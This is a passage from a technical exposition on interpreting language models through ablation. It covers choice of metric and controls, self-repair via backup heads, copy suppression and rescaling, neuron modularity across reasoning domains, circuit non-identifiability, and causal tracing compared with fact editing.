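Tian recommends retraining the network with normalization that does not average along the sequence, then repeating the ablation. If the conclusion changes, the original result depended partly on normalization. The check matters most when labels come in long runs, because the overall average carries little information when labels switch often. Ordinary language models normalize each token separately, so normalization can't pass information between tokens. It can in two of the 13 published models that Tian checked, in fields such as genomics and speech.

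### Judging a reported ablation

The first things to look for in a reported ablation are the replacement value and the prompts used to calculate it. The next are which tokens the experimenter changed and whether the network was retrained. After those, how the deficit was measured also matters a great deal.

Measuring an ablation's effect by the change in probability can exaggerate some effects and hide others. Suppose the right answer's logit is 6 higher than that of its only rival, which gives it a probability of 99.8 per cent. An ablation that cuts the lead to 3 lowers the probability by 4.5 percentage points. A second ablation that removes the remaining 3 lowers it by 45 points. The two components contributed equally to the logit difference, but the second looks ten times as important when measured by probability.

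*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric could affect a well-known claim about where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The claim was that the important processing happens at the last token of the subject, such as "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower". A ratio of how strongly the effects favoured that token was 4.33 using probability but only 1.22 using logit difference. Logit difference is usually the safer choice for patching because separate effects on it tend to add up. It can still miss a change that shifts the logits of both answers equally, so it is better to report more than one metric.

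The prompts need to be as varied as the cases the claim covers. An attention head that matters for "Mary gave the apple to" may be tracking names, word order or the repetition of "Mary". Because a test that always changes the same feature can't distinguish these explanations, it is better to alter the prompt in several ways, especially ways for which the explanations predict different results.

Removing the same number of random components shows whether any damage of that size would have produced the deficit. In the mathematics experiment, removing the five chosen attention heads lowered the GSM8K score by 40.6 per cent, while removing five random heads lowered it by about 6 per cent. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) used the same kind of control to test whether a few components were enough for a prediction. In one small language model, eight neurons and attention channels typically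 produced the right token with everything else at that position set to zero. Eight random ones failed on all 115 predictions tested.

Removing an equal number of random components is not always a fair control. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, studied Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 18 layers with a fast form of attention and six with the standard form. Removing the six standard layers lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks from about 0.48 to 0.210, and removing six random layers lowered it to 0.206. These scores gave no evidence that the standard layers were special, but both were so low that a difference would have been hard to see.

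Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, did differ. It was 7.6 in the intact model, 625 without the six standard layers and 41,154 on average without six random ones. Borobia and colleagues suggest that removing a chosen kind of layer can do less damage than removing random layers, but they advise caution because the random results varied so much. One of the five random trials accounts for nearly all of the average. The layers removed in that trial included the first, and perplexity was 204,370. The other four trials averaged 350, less than the 625 for the standard layers. The first layer uses the fast form of attention, so it could not have been among the six standard ones. A fairer control would have matched the layers' positions as well as their number.

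## Measuring self-repair in language models

When researchers remove an attention head from a language model, the logit of the right answer often falls by less than the head was adding to it. They call the difference self-repair. This is the compensation in the supermarket example, where closing a till that served 20 customers an hour reduced the number the shop served by only 6 an hour. In a language model, researchers can calculate self-repair for any head on any token and trace it to the later components that changed. They still disagree about whether those components are making up for a loss or doing what they always do.

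### The loss that doesn't appear

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on a piece of text and record what each component adds to the residual stream.
2. Work out how much the head's addition alone raises the logit of the correct next token, with the final rescaling held at its normal value. This is the head's direct effect.
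3. Replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and let every later component respond.
4. Record how much the head's direct effect changed and how much the logit changed.
5. Subtract one from the other:

- self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. Its output on unrelated text usually has no direct effect on that logit, so substituting that output changes the direct effect by about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

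A researcher can also split the 0.3 into the change in what later attention heads add directly to the logit, the same change for later MLP layers, and a remainder that comes from the final rescaling.

Self-repair can be negative. If the logit in this example had fallen by 0.7, self-repair would be −0.2, because some later component did worse without the head's output. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage and do not count it as repair. Repair and breakage can occur together, so a self-repair of zero may mean that nothing responded or that the two cancelled out. The measure is also of little use for a head that works entirely through other components.

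### Backup heads, the Hydra effect and copy suppression

Kevin Wang and colleagues came across self-repair in 2022 while working out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple. Three attention heads, which they called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. When they removed these heads, the model still mostly preferred the correct name, because other heads had begun to copy it. The researchers identified eight of these and called them backup name movers.

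*Conditional Co-Ablation* measures this hand-over. In the intact model, the correct name leads the other name by 2.57 logits. Removing the three name movers lowers the lead only to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise was sustaining the lead, the researchers removed the name movers again while holding the backups at their normal outputs, and the lead shrank by a further 0.57. That is only about half of the 1.11 the backups had gained, so other components presumably offset the rest.

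The backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. The researchers removed the name movers and ranked all the other heads by how much more important each became. They scored the ranking on a scale where 1 means that every backup ranks above every other head and 0.5 is chance, and it scored 0.941. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at a similar depth, the score was 0.40.

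Most of this early work used sentences written to a template, and GPT-2 small is tiny by modern standards. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it prompts that test factual recall, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and removed whole attention layers instead of single heads. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the layer had been adding to it. They had expected it to fall by at least that much, since removing a layer might also disrupt later ones.

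In one example, removing attention layer 18 increased the contribution of layer 20 and hardly changed the other attention layers. *The Hydra Effect* names this response after the mythical serpent that grew new heads when it lost one, but acknowledges that the name is not quite accurate, because sometimes only one head grows and on average the model does not fully compensate for the loss. The model did this even though it was trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so teaches some networks to cope with missing parts.

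McGrath and colleagues also found that some late MLP layers lowered the logit of the leading answer in the intact model, and lowered it less after the ablation. So some of the apparent repair came from these layers suppressing the answer less.

Later in 2023, Callum McDougall and colleagues described an attention head in GPT-2 small that does this. If the model is about to predict a word that has already appeared in the text, head 7 of layer 10 attends back to that word and lowers its logit. They called this copy suppression. Removing the name movers weakens the prediction of "John", so the head suppresses it less and the logit of "John" recovers a little. Part of what Wang and colleagues had seen therefore didn't involve a backup.

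### Self-repair in ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs outside specially written prompts. They removed attention heads one at a time from models of several families and sizes, and ran the models on up to a million tokens of the varied text that some of them had been trained on. Each head only occasionally has a large effect on the prediction of the next token, so they focused on the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

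Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was partial and very uneven. When a given head was ablated, the model might lose nearly all of that head's direct effect on one token but predict the next token better than before. Some heads with large direct effects showed no clear relation between the direct effect and the loss.

One cause turned out to be simple arithmetic. After the last layer, the model divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the vector makes it shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the vector grows. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it:

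- change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, a self-repair of 0.19, without any other component changing its output. This sort of repair multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it restores no information and cannot change which token ranks first.

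Rushing and Nanda could isolate this effect because some models run each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel. In these models, only the rescaling comes after a head in the last layer, yet some of these heads still showed repair. When Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M with output from unrelated text, the rescaling divisor shrank on 91 per cent of the selected tokens, and it shrank on all of them when they used zeros instead. For another head in that model, replacing the output with zeros could raise the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token.

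They estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. For this average, they counted negative shares as 0 and shares above 100 per cent as 100. The paper also gives 30 per cent as the share of all self-repair that rescaling explains, which would be a different quantity whenever repair is incomplete. They advise treating the number as a rough indication.

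Rushing and Nanda traced the other cause to individual neurons, whereas McGrath and colleagues had seen a similar effect in whole MLP layers. Some neurons in the final layer normally lower the logit that an earlier head raises, and lower it less when that head is removed. In Llama-7B, the neuron that helped most made up for at least 10 per cent of the removed head's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of cases. But choosing the best of the layer's 11,008 neurons after seeing the results makes a few of them look more decisive than they are. Rushing and Nanda suspect that roughly 40 per cent of the neurons change slightly, in both directions, and that these changes largely cancel out. The helpful neurons also differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 per cent of the tokens where repair was strongest.

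Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that models have spare heads because the running sum is a draft of the final prediction, and each layer revises the running sum to improve it. Several heads might then be able to do the same job, with later heads doing less of it if an earlier one has already done it. In support, they found that the backup name movers began copying names when given the input that the name movers normally receive. As evidence against this explanation, heads that perform some very basic operations, such as looking up the previous token, do not seem to be repaired.

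They concluded that self-repair was too noisy to have a single clear explanation. They were less worried about its effect on the search for circuits, which only has to establish whether a component matters. A few components matter far more than the rest, and partial repair seldom hides them. A researcher may still wrongly include or leave out components near the borderline.

### A head that adds 2 and a loss of 1

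Neurons that counteract a head less once it is removed make it hard to say what self-repair measures. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, and a later unit always adds minus half of whatever the head adds. Together they add 2 − 1 = 1. When a researcher removes the head, the unit adds 0, so the logit falls by 1, and the equation gives a self-repair of −1 − (−2) = 1. Half of the head's contribution appears to have been repaired, although nothing switched on and the unit followed the same rule throughout.

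A true backup, which is silent until the head fails, can give the same result.

| | Later unit opposes the head | Later unit is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Head writes | 2 | 2 |
| Later unit writes | −1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 2 |
| Later unit writes after the head is removed | 0 | 1 |
| Total after the head is removed | 0 | 1 |
| Fall in the total | 1 | 1 |
| Self-repair | 1 | 1 |
| Fall if the later unit is held at its normal output | 2 | 2 |
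| Total if only the later unit is removed | 2 | 2 |

*Conditional Co-Ablation* tested the backups by holding them steady. Doing the same to the later unit shows that it is responsible for the repair, but doesn't distinguish the two columns. Removing the later unit from the intact model does distinguish them, because the total rises from 1 to 2 if the unit was opposing the head and stays at 1 if it was an idle backup.

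So does the head contribute 2 or 1? If the question is what the head itself writes towards the answer, it contributes 2. If somebody wants to delete the head to make the model smaller, the relevant number is 1, since that is what the model will lose. But if they have already deleted the later unit, removing the head costs 2 in either column. The head's Shapley value, which averages over the order of removal, is 1.5 in both. (The later unit's is −0.5 when it opposes the head and 0.5 when it is a backup.)

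Rushing and Nanda consider a head that has a large direct effect but whose loss the model repairs perfectly, and ask whether it is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. Such a head is important in the sense that it contributes a lot to the intact model's output, but not in the sense that the model would do worse without it.

### Reducing a signal by degrees

Deleting a part compares only two states, with and without it, so it cannot show how the rest of the model responds in between. Ahmad and colleagues reduced a component's signal in steps, using a dose scale that measures how far a replacement value is from neutral. The doses ran from the component's normal output (1) through no signal (0) to its output on the matched prompt (−1). A backup that activates only after a failure should stay flat at first as the dose falls, then rise, whereas a unit that always opposes the signal should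 change steadily from the beginning.

They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model read factual statements and answered "True" or "False" to each. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact they asserted, and the researchers kept the pairs the model judged correctly. They measured how far the logits for the right answer exceeded those for the wrong one.

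In each model, one or two neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, accounted for much of the answer. Replacing the core's output with its output on the opposite statement reduced the right answer's lead by 53 to 57 per cent. They then looked at 81 directions later in the models. A direction here is a neuron, or a piece of a head's or layer's output, that always writes along the same vector. They chose directions whose vectors raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "wrong" and "lie".

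For each direction they set the core to a certain dose, replaced the direction's activity with its activity on the partner statement, and recorded how much of the lead disappeared. That amount, E, is the direction's contribution at that dose. It is positive if the direction supports the right answer and negative if it opposes it. They found that E roughly follows a straight line:

- E = own + gamma × dose

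"Own" is what the direction contributes when the core carries no information about the answer, and gamma is how strongly the direction responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative gamma a counterweight and one with a positive gamma a relay. For one Mistral neuron, own is −0.39 and gamma is −0.40. The line gives a contribution of −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 at a dose of 0, and about zero at a dose of −1. A researcher who removed the core's signal might count the 0.40 rise in this neuron's contribution as repair, even though at a dose of 0 the neuron still pushes against the right answer, about half as strongly as in the intact model.

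Of the 81 directions, 68 responded reliably to the core, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues conclude from this that self-repair has one explanation after all. On their account, the model contains connections that oppose the core all the time, and an ablation releases them.

Some of the evidence for this is good. The strength of a direction's response can be partly predicted from the stored weights, without running the model. The more closely what the core writes matches what the direction reads, the larger gamma tends to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. However, the weights don't predict whether gamma is positive or negative, and they predict a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well as they predict gamma. The strongest counterweights also appear in versions of the models that had not yet been trained to follow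 instructions.

The figure of 68 out of 81 overstates the evidence for a straight line, because it counts the directions whose gamma differs from zero, and a curved response can also have a nonzero gamma. The researchers also fitted lines to three doses and then measured two more, at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines typically missed the new measurements by 9 per cent of the direction's range. Joining the neighbouring measurements instead gave about a quarter of the squared error, so the true responses are slightly curved. They flatten out beyond a dose of −1.

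Each measurement is also an average over about 500 pairs of statements. If a unit switched on abruptly but at a different dose for each pair, its average could still change smoothly. Curves for single pairs would be a better test of abrupt switching.

Ahmad and colleagues report that rescaling explains at most 4.5 per cent of the change in a direction's contribution. This figure is not directly comparable with Rushing and Nanda's 30 per cent, because the two come from different interventions. Ahmad and colleagues measured one direction in each of three models after swapping the core's output for another of similar or greater size. Such a swap need not shorten the final vector, whereas a deletion usually does, and they say that their figure does not apply to deletions.

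The results come from a preprint on one task with a one-word answer. Choosing directions by their vocabulary may have favoured counterweights, and Ahmad and colleagues say that the ratio of 52 to 16 is specific to their selection. They also tested heads they had not chosen themselves, which Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The copy suppression head had the largest gamma in magnitude, at −0.89, and the next largest was −0.13.

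### Opposition and real backups

A unit with a negative gamma can still support the right answer. One direction in Mistral has an own value of 0.30 and a gamma of −0.08, so it adds 0.22 in support of that answer in the intact model and 0.30 when the core's signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues count it as a counterweight, but most people would call it a backup that was already partly active.

The backup name movers look much like this. Together they add 0.57 in the intact model, so "dormant", the word that *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses for backups, is too strong for the group. The paper also found that their contribution grew as more of the three name movers were removed, which fits a steady response better than a switch. But the paper's ranking picks out heads that matter more after the name movers are gone. In the table above, the opposing unit matters less once the head is gone, because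 it has nothing left to oppose. The high score for the known backups therefore suggests that they do more than reduce their opposition.

The opposition and the backups can be measured separately. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the repair in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, on the same kind of sentence. They removed the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the correct name. The model repaired 0.97 logits of the loss:

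- 0.32 came from copy suppression heads that eased off
- 0.51 came from all the other heads and MLP layers
- the remaining 0.14 came from the final rescaling

The first figure could not have been much larger, because in the intact model those heads lowered the correct name's lead by only 0.41. But not all of the 0.51 comes from backups. Gupta and colleagues counted only a few heads as suppressors, so any MLP neuron that opposed the correct name less would be in the second group. Their figures therefore give a lower limit on the share of repair that comes from reduced opposition, but do not show how much comes from backups.

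They also tested what the backups respond to by removing the retrieval heads' output from the input of selected later heads and leaving it in place everywhere else. The selected backups, which had become more active after a full ablation, hardly responded or became slightly less active. Their earlier increase evidently depended on more than the output missing from their own input. Some other component must have passed the disturbance on to them, and a rule that links a backup directly to the removed head would leave that component out.

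The mix also changes with the size of the model. Gupta and colleagues compared six models from the Pythia family, which differ in size but learned from the same text in the same order. They removed enough of the retrieval heads to take away about 0.8 logits of direct contribution from each model, then repeated the ablation while preventing some of the later heads from adjusting. The smallest and largest models gave these results:

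| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Fall in the correct name's lead | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| Fall with selected backups held steady | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Fall with backups and suppressors held steady | 0.73 | 1.02 |

The smaller model repaired the whole loss, and the correct name's lead grew slightly. Most of the repair depended on the suppressors, since the loss was only 0.08 when the researchers held the backups steady but rose to 0.73 when they held the suppressors steady too. The larger model repaired only about a third of the loss, and there the backups mattered more than the suppressors. With both held steady, its loss exceeded the removed heads' direct contribution. Presumably some other component had been relying on those heads, and the repair had been compensating for that too.

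Gupta and colleagues propose an explanation for the difference. They worked out what each model would predict if it stopped after each layer. In the four smaller models, the correct name's lead rose above its final value and then fell back, while in the two largest it was highest at the end. Smaller models may overshoot and use suppression to correct for it, which leaves more suppression to release when a retrieval head fails. The overshoot and the suppression broadly rose and fell together during training, which fits this explanation, but nobody intervened during training to test it.

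This matters for anyone who uses small models to learn about large ones. Ablation can make a retrieval head in the smallest Pythia model look dispensable and a similar head in the largest look important, even if their direct contributions to the answer are equal. The models that Ahmad and colleagues tested are between these two in size but belong to other families, so the Pythia results don't show how much self-repair to expect from each source in those models.

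Self-repair can also occur when heads are damaged but not deleted. Gupta and colleagues also rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to very low precision, using a deliberately poor method. The heads still worked but added 1.70 logits less than before, while the correct name's lead fell by only 0.54.

### Is a self-repairing model regulating itself?

The unit that writes minus half of what the head wrote halves the head's effect on the logit, as a feedback regulator with a loop gain of 1 would. But a feedback regulator senses the variable it controls, so it opposes disturbances from any source, while the unit senses only the head's output. If an experimenter adds 2 directly to the logit after the unit has acted, the unit does not respond and the logit rises by the full 2. Engineers call this arrangement feedforward because the correction depends on a measurement of the cause, not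 the result.

Within a single run, a later layer can read an earlier layer's output but cannot send anything back, so no part of the model can check the finished logit and correct it before the run ends. If Rushing and Nanda are right that each layer improves on a draft, a stack of layers would behave a little like a regulator, because each could correct the errors of the layers before it. But the number of corrections is limited by the number of layers left, and an error in the last layer gets no correction except what the rescaling happens to provide. The layers also have no access to the right answer, so they can correct a draft only towards what the rest of the text makes likely.

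Generating text does create a loop, because each token the model produces becomes part of the input to the next run. If an ablation makes the model write a wrong name, a later run can detect that the name doesn't fit and write a correction. This counts as feedback regulation because the model corrects an error in its own output. The correction comes at least one token after the error, so an experimenter who looks only at the logits for the next token will miss it.

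To test whether a model corrects itself in this way, an experimenter could ablate a component for a few tokens, let the model continue, and count how often it corrects the resulting error. The experimenter should also give the same text, error included, to an undisturbed model. If that model corrects the error equally often, the correction is a response to the error in the text rather than to any detection of the ablation. The ablation can also affect later tokens through the internal vectors the model stores for earlier ones, even when the text shows no sign of it. A second comparison removes this effect by recalculating those vectors from the text in an undisturbed model.

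Ablating heads during the recovery can then show which heads the recovery depends on. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) applies this approach to a related problem, recovery from corrupted input text. The experimenters make four, six or all eight heads in one layer spread their attention evenly over the text so far, so that they can no longer pick out particular words. They then measure how well the model copes with the corrupted input. The same ablation could be used to study recovery from a disturbance inside the model, although a head that is needed to read the text at all would look as if it were needed for the recovery.

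### Training after a removal

The loop is much stronger when researchers retrain a model after removing part of it. Training compares the model's predictions with the right answers and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It continues as long as an error remains, like the integrating controller that completely hid the loss of a heater. Suppose an ablation leaves a logit 3 short of its target and each training step closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The shortfall is about 0.36 after 20 steps and 0.04 after 40. The repair uses the network's remaining weights, but the training procedure, not the network, detects the error and changes them.

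In 2024 Michelle Lo and colleagues removed neurons associated with particular concepts from language models and then trained the models further. The concepts reappeared in other neurons. Because the training changed the weights, this recovery is more like that of the monkeys that learned to make decisions with part of the cortex silenced than like the Hydra effect.

A concept's reappearance during retraining is weak evidence about whether the removed neurons had represented it, because a model can relearn a concept in neurons that were previously unrelated to it. Measuring the model immediately after the removal shows what it lost, and measuring it during retraining shows how easily it can replace the loss. If performance returns after far less training than the original learning took, the model probably kept something useful, such as other neurons that represented related concepts or components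 that could still use the concept once it was available again.

Ahmad and colleagues suggest a version of the second possibility. When someone suppresses a piece of knowledge by fixing one direction in the model, the components that used to respond to that direction are still there, with their weights unchanged. Retraining would then need to restore only the missing signal. They have not tested this conjecture. One test would be to suppress the same knowledge in two copies of a model, damage the components that respond to it in one copy, and do equal damage elsewhere in the other. If the conjecture is right, the first copy should take longer to relearn the knowledge.

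## Testing a proposed location

Damage to almost any part of a complicated system changes something, so a deficit after an ablation is weak evidence that the function is located there. The case is stronger if the damage spares other functions, if similar damage elsewhere does less harm, and if intervening at the location changes the behaviour in a predicted way. Researchers have tried these checks on proposed locations in brains and language models, and several well-known locations have failed at least one check.

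### Task difficulty and double dissociation

Suppose two tasks draw on the same mental resource. One needs 80 units of it, the other needs 40, and a healthy brain has 100. An injury that leaves 60 units stops the harder task and spares the easier one, a pattern neuropsychologists call a single dissociation. Someone who saw only this patient might conclude that the injury had hit a part devoted to the harder task, although both tasks use the same parts.

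If two tasks rely on the same resource and differ only in how much they need, no injury can impair the easier task alone, because any amount that is enough for the harder task is also enough for the easier one. In a double dissociation, a term Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955, each of two patients can do a task that the other cannot. One of them can therefore do the harder task but not the easier one, which a difference in difficulty can't explain. In the classic example, Paul Broca's patients understood speech but could hardly produce it, while Carl Wernicke's spoke fluently but made little sense and understood little. The two groups had damage in different areas.

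Networks that are more like brains can also produce double dissociations on shared hardware, as the Donkey Kong chip did. In 1995 David Plaut examined a network that he and Tim Shallice had trained to read words through their meanings. Damaging the connections from spelling to meaning impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones. Severe damage to the clean-up connections, which refined the network's first approximation of a meaning, impaired concrete words more. The network used both sets of connections to read every word, but concrete words had richer meanings in the model and relied more on clean-up.

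Plaut also found that equally severe lesions could have different effects depending on which connections they happened to hit. A researcher with enough patients to choose from could therefore find two who show a double dissociation partly by luck. A reliable double dissociation shows that two tasks don't depend on the same parts to the same degree, but it doesn't show that each task has its own module.

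### Neurons for language, logic, physics and people

Language models allow this kind of test on a scale that would be impossible with patients. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each domain corresponds to a network that neuroscientists have identified in the human brain. A physical task might be to judge whether an iron chain floats or sinks, and a social task might be to judge how someone feels after losing a competition.

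For each task, the researchers estimated which MLP neurons contributed most to the right answer and selected the top 0.1 per cent. They then ablated those neurons while the model did a different task, replacing their outputs with those from a matched prompt with a different answer. Using a different task matters because neurons chosen for their effect on one task are bound to affect it.

Across six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, this lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains. But 20 of the 46 tasks were formal reasoning, so that domain accounted for 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. Many of those tasks are closely related, such as adding two numbers and adding three. Weighting the four domains equally gives a same-domain average of 19.1 points. The effect was weakest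 for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 outside it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

Han and colleagues repeated the experiment in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with two other replacement values. In each cell below, the number before the slash is the loss in percentage points on other tasks in the same domain, and the number after it is the loss on tasks in the other three domains.

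| Neurons ablated | Matched prompt | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

In all 12 cells, ablation reduces performance more in the neurons' own domain than outside it, so in this model the specificity doesn't depend on the replacement value, but the size of the deficit does. The physical-reasoning neurons look eight times as important when the replacement values come from a matched prompt as when they are the mean, because values from a matched prompt push the model towards a wrong answer.

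Whether these groups of neurons count as modules depends partly on how many neurons each group includes. When Han and colleagues ablated the top 5 per cent of neurons in the same model instead of the top 0.1 per cent, the loss in other domains rose from 2.0 to 16.6 points. The specialization is therefore concentrated in a small core, and the neurons further down the ranking serve several domains.

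Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary and format. Seven of the nine physical tasks use one template, for example, so the neurons might respond to the wording rather than the physics. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, which can represent the words but fails the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This is only weak evidence against the wording explanation, because neurons that support right answers are hard to identify in a model that rarely gives them.

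### Twelve neurons and 4,096 subsets

Even if ablating a group of neurons has a specific effect, another group might do the same job. A 2026 demonstration by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, did not rule this out. The model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". After Goodfire removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 24 per cent. When Goodfire instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was 91 per cent.

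In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much of such a group a model needs. A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every one.

The first experiment used a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Yavuz chose 12 neurons mainly for how much zeroing them reduced the model's preference for the right answer. Zeroing all 12 cut the right answer's lead by 27 per cent, whereas zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effects of the individual neurons added up almost exactly to the combined effect, and they carried over to rephrased questions and to ten new ones. Most researchers would have accepted these results as evidence that the neurons were the function's location.

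Yavuz then resampled the same neurons, giving them the outputs they had produced on other capital questions. The lead hardly changed, the opposite of the zero-ablation result. The neurons' outputs were nearly constant across questions, typically deviating by 0.12 from a level of about 2.5. The model needed that steady level, but there was no sign that the neurons carried information about a particular capital. Comparing them with random neurons could not have revealed this, because that comparison shows only whether the chosen neurons matter more than others.

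The second experiment reproduced the *Lion King* effect in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. It used two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" Yavuz patched 12 neurons, replacing their outputs with those from a question about the first step alone, to see whether the model would answer "France" instead of "Paris". The patch made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases, and patching random neurons never did.

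Zero ablation and resampling roughly agreed this time. On a group of neurons in Qwen3-1.7B chosen by zero ablation, zero ablation removed 131 per cent of the right answer's lead and resampling removed 137 per cent, so both put a wrong answer ahead. The disagreement in the first experiment was therefore specific to those neurons, and researchers have to check whether the two methods agree on each new group.

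Changing the answer rarely required patching all 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse the preference.

Simple addition could produce two separate sets of neurons that are each sufficient, even if there aren't two separate mechanisms. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits and each neuron can reduce the lead by 0.7. Any five neurons are then enough to eliminate the lead, and a group of 12 contains two sets of five that don't overlap. If the lead is 5 logits, eight neurons are needed, and any two sets of eight drawn from 12 must overlap. Yavuz's results fit this account. Separate sufficient subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the lead was below 4 logits, but in only four of the 13 where it was larger.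 However, Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, and all of these findings concern small models and neurons picked largely because they matter individually.

### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

Yavuz searched only among neurons already chosen. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched whole networks small enough to check exhaustively. They asked whether the standard tests of an explanation can single out just one, a property they called identifiability, borrowing the term from statistics.

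Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers listed every smaller network inside it that still computed XOR with everything else removed, and found 85. Each of these circuits could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, which gave 45,543 explanations in all.

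They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two methods of computing XOR and searching the network for places that behaved like the steps of each. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each of the two methods. When the search started from circuits, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five.

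By these tests, then, such explanations are not identifiable, but the tests are lenient. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a circuit doesn't have to get much right. Running each circuit alone shows that it is sufficient, but not that the intact network relies on it. A further test would be to ablate each circuit in the intact network, which might eliminate many of the 85.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may differ from these toy networks, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones. Preferring the simplest circuit would not solve the problem either, since it could mean rejecting a completely different explanation just because its circuit has one more neuron.

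They also ask whether it matters if an explanation is unique. Several explanations may be equally useful for predicting or controlling a network. Uniqueness matters more for localization, because someone who says a function is in one place usually means that it isn't somewhere else.

### Editing a fact where it seems to be

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues located facts in language models with causal tracing, which adds noise to a sentence's subject and then tests which layers bring back the right answer when their original activations are restored. The results pointed to MLP layers in the early and middle parts of the model. They then built ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing the weights of one such layer. It worked well, which seemed to confirm that they had found the right location.

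If causal tracing finds the layers where a model stores a fact, editing should work best in those layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. At layer 6, where the editing method ROME is normally applied in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The layer edited explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

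ROME may have been too successful to provide a fair test of tracing. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little for tracing to predict. They also tried other editing methods and other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. That left more to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 points.

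This result may mean that tracing found the wrong place. Li and Janson's optimal constant gave a much sharper location than noise did, so it would be worth repeating the comparison with editing on a map made with that constant.

Hase and colleagues prefer another reading, in which tracing shows where the model carries a fact while it processes a sentence, and editing shows where a change to the weights can override that fact. Someone could make passengers miss a train by altering the timetable, the announcer's script or the display board, so success with the display board doesn't show that the station keeps its timetable there. They suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that some happen to.

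### What later edits have shown

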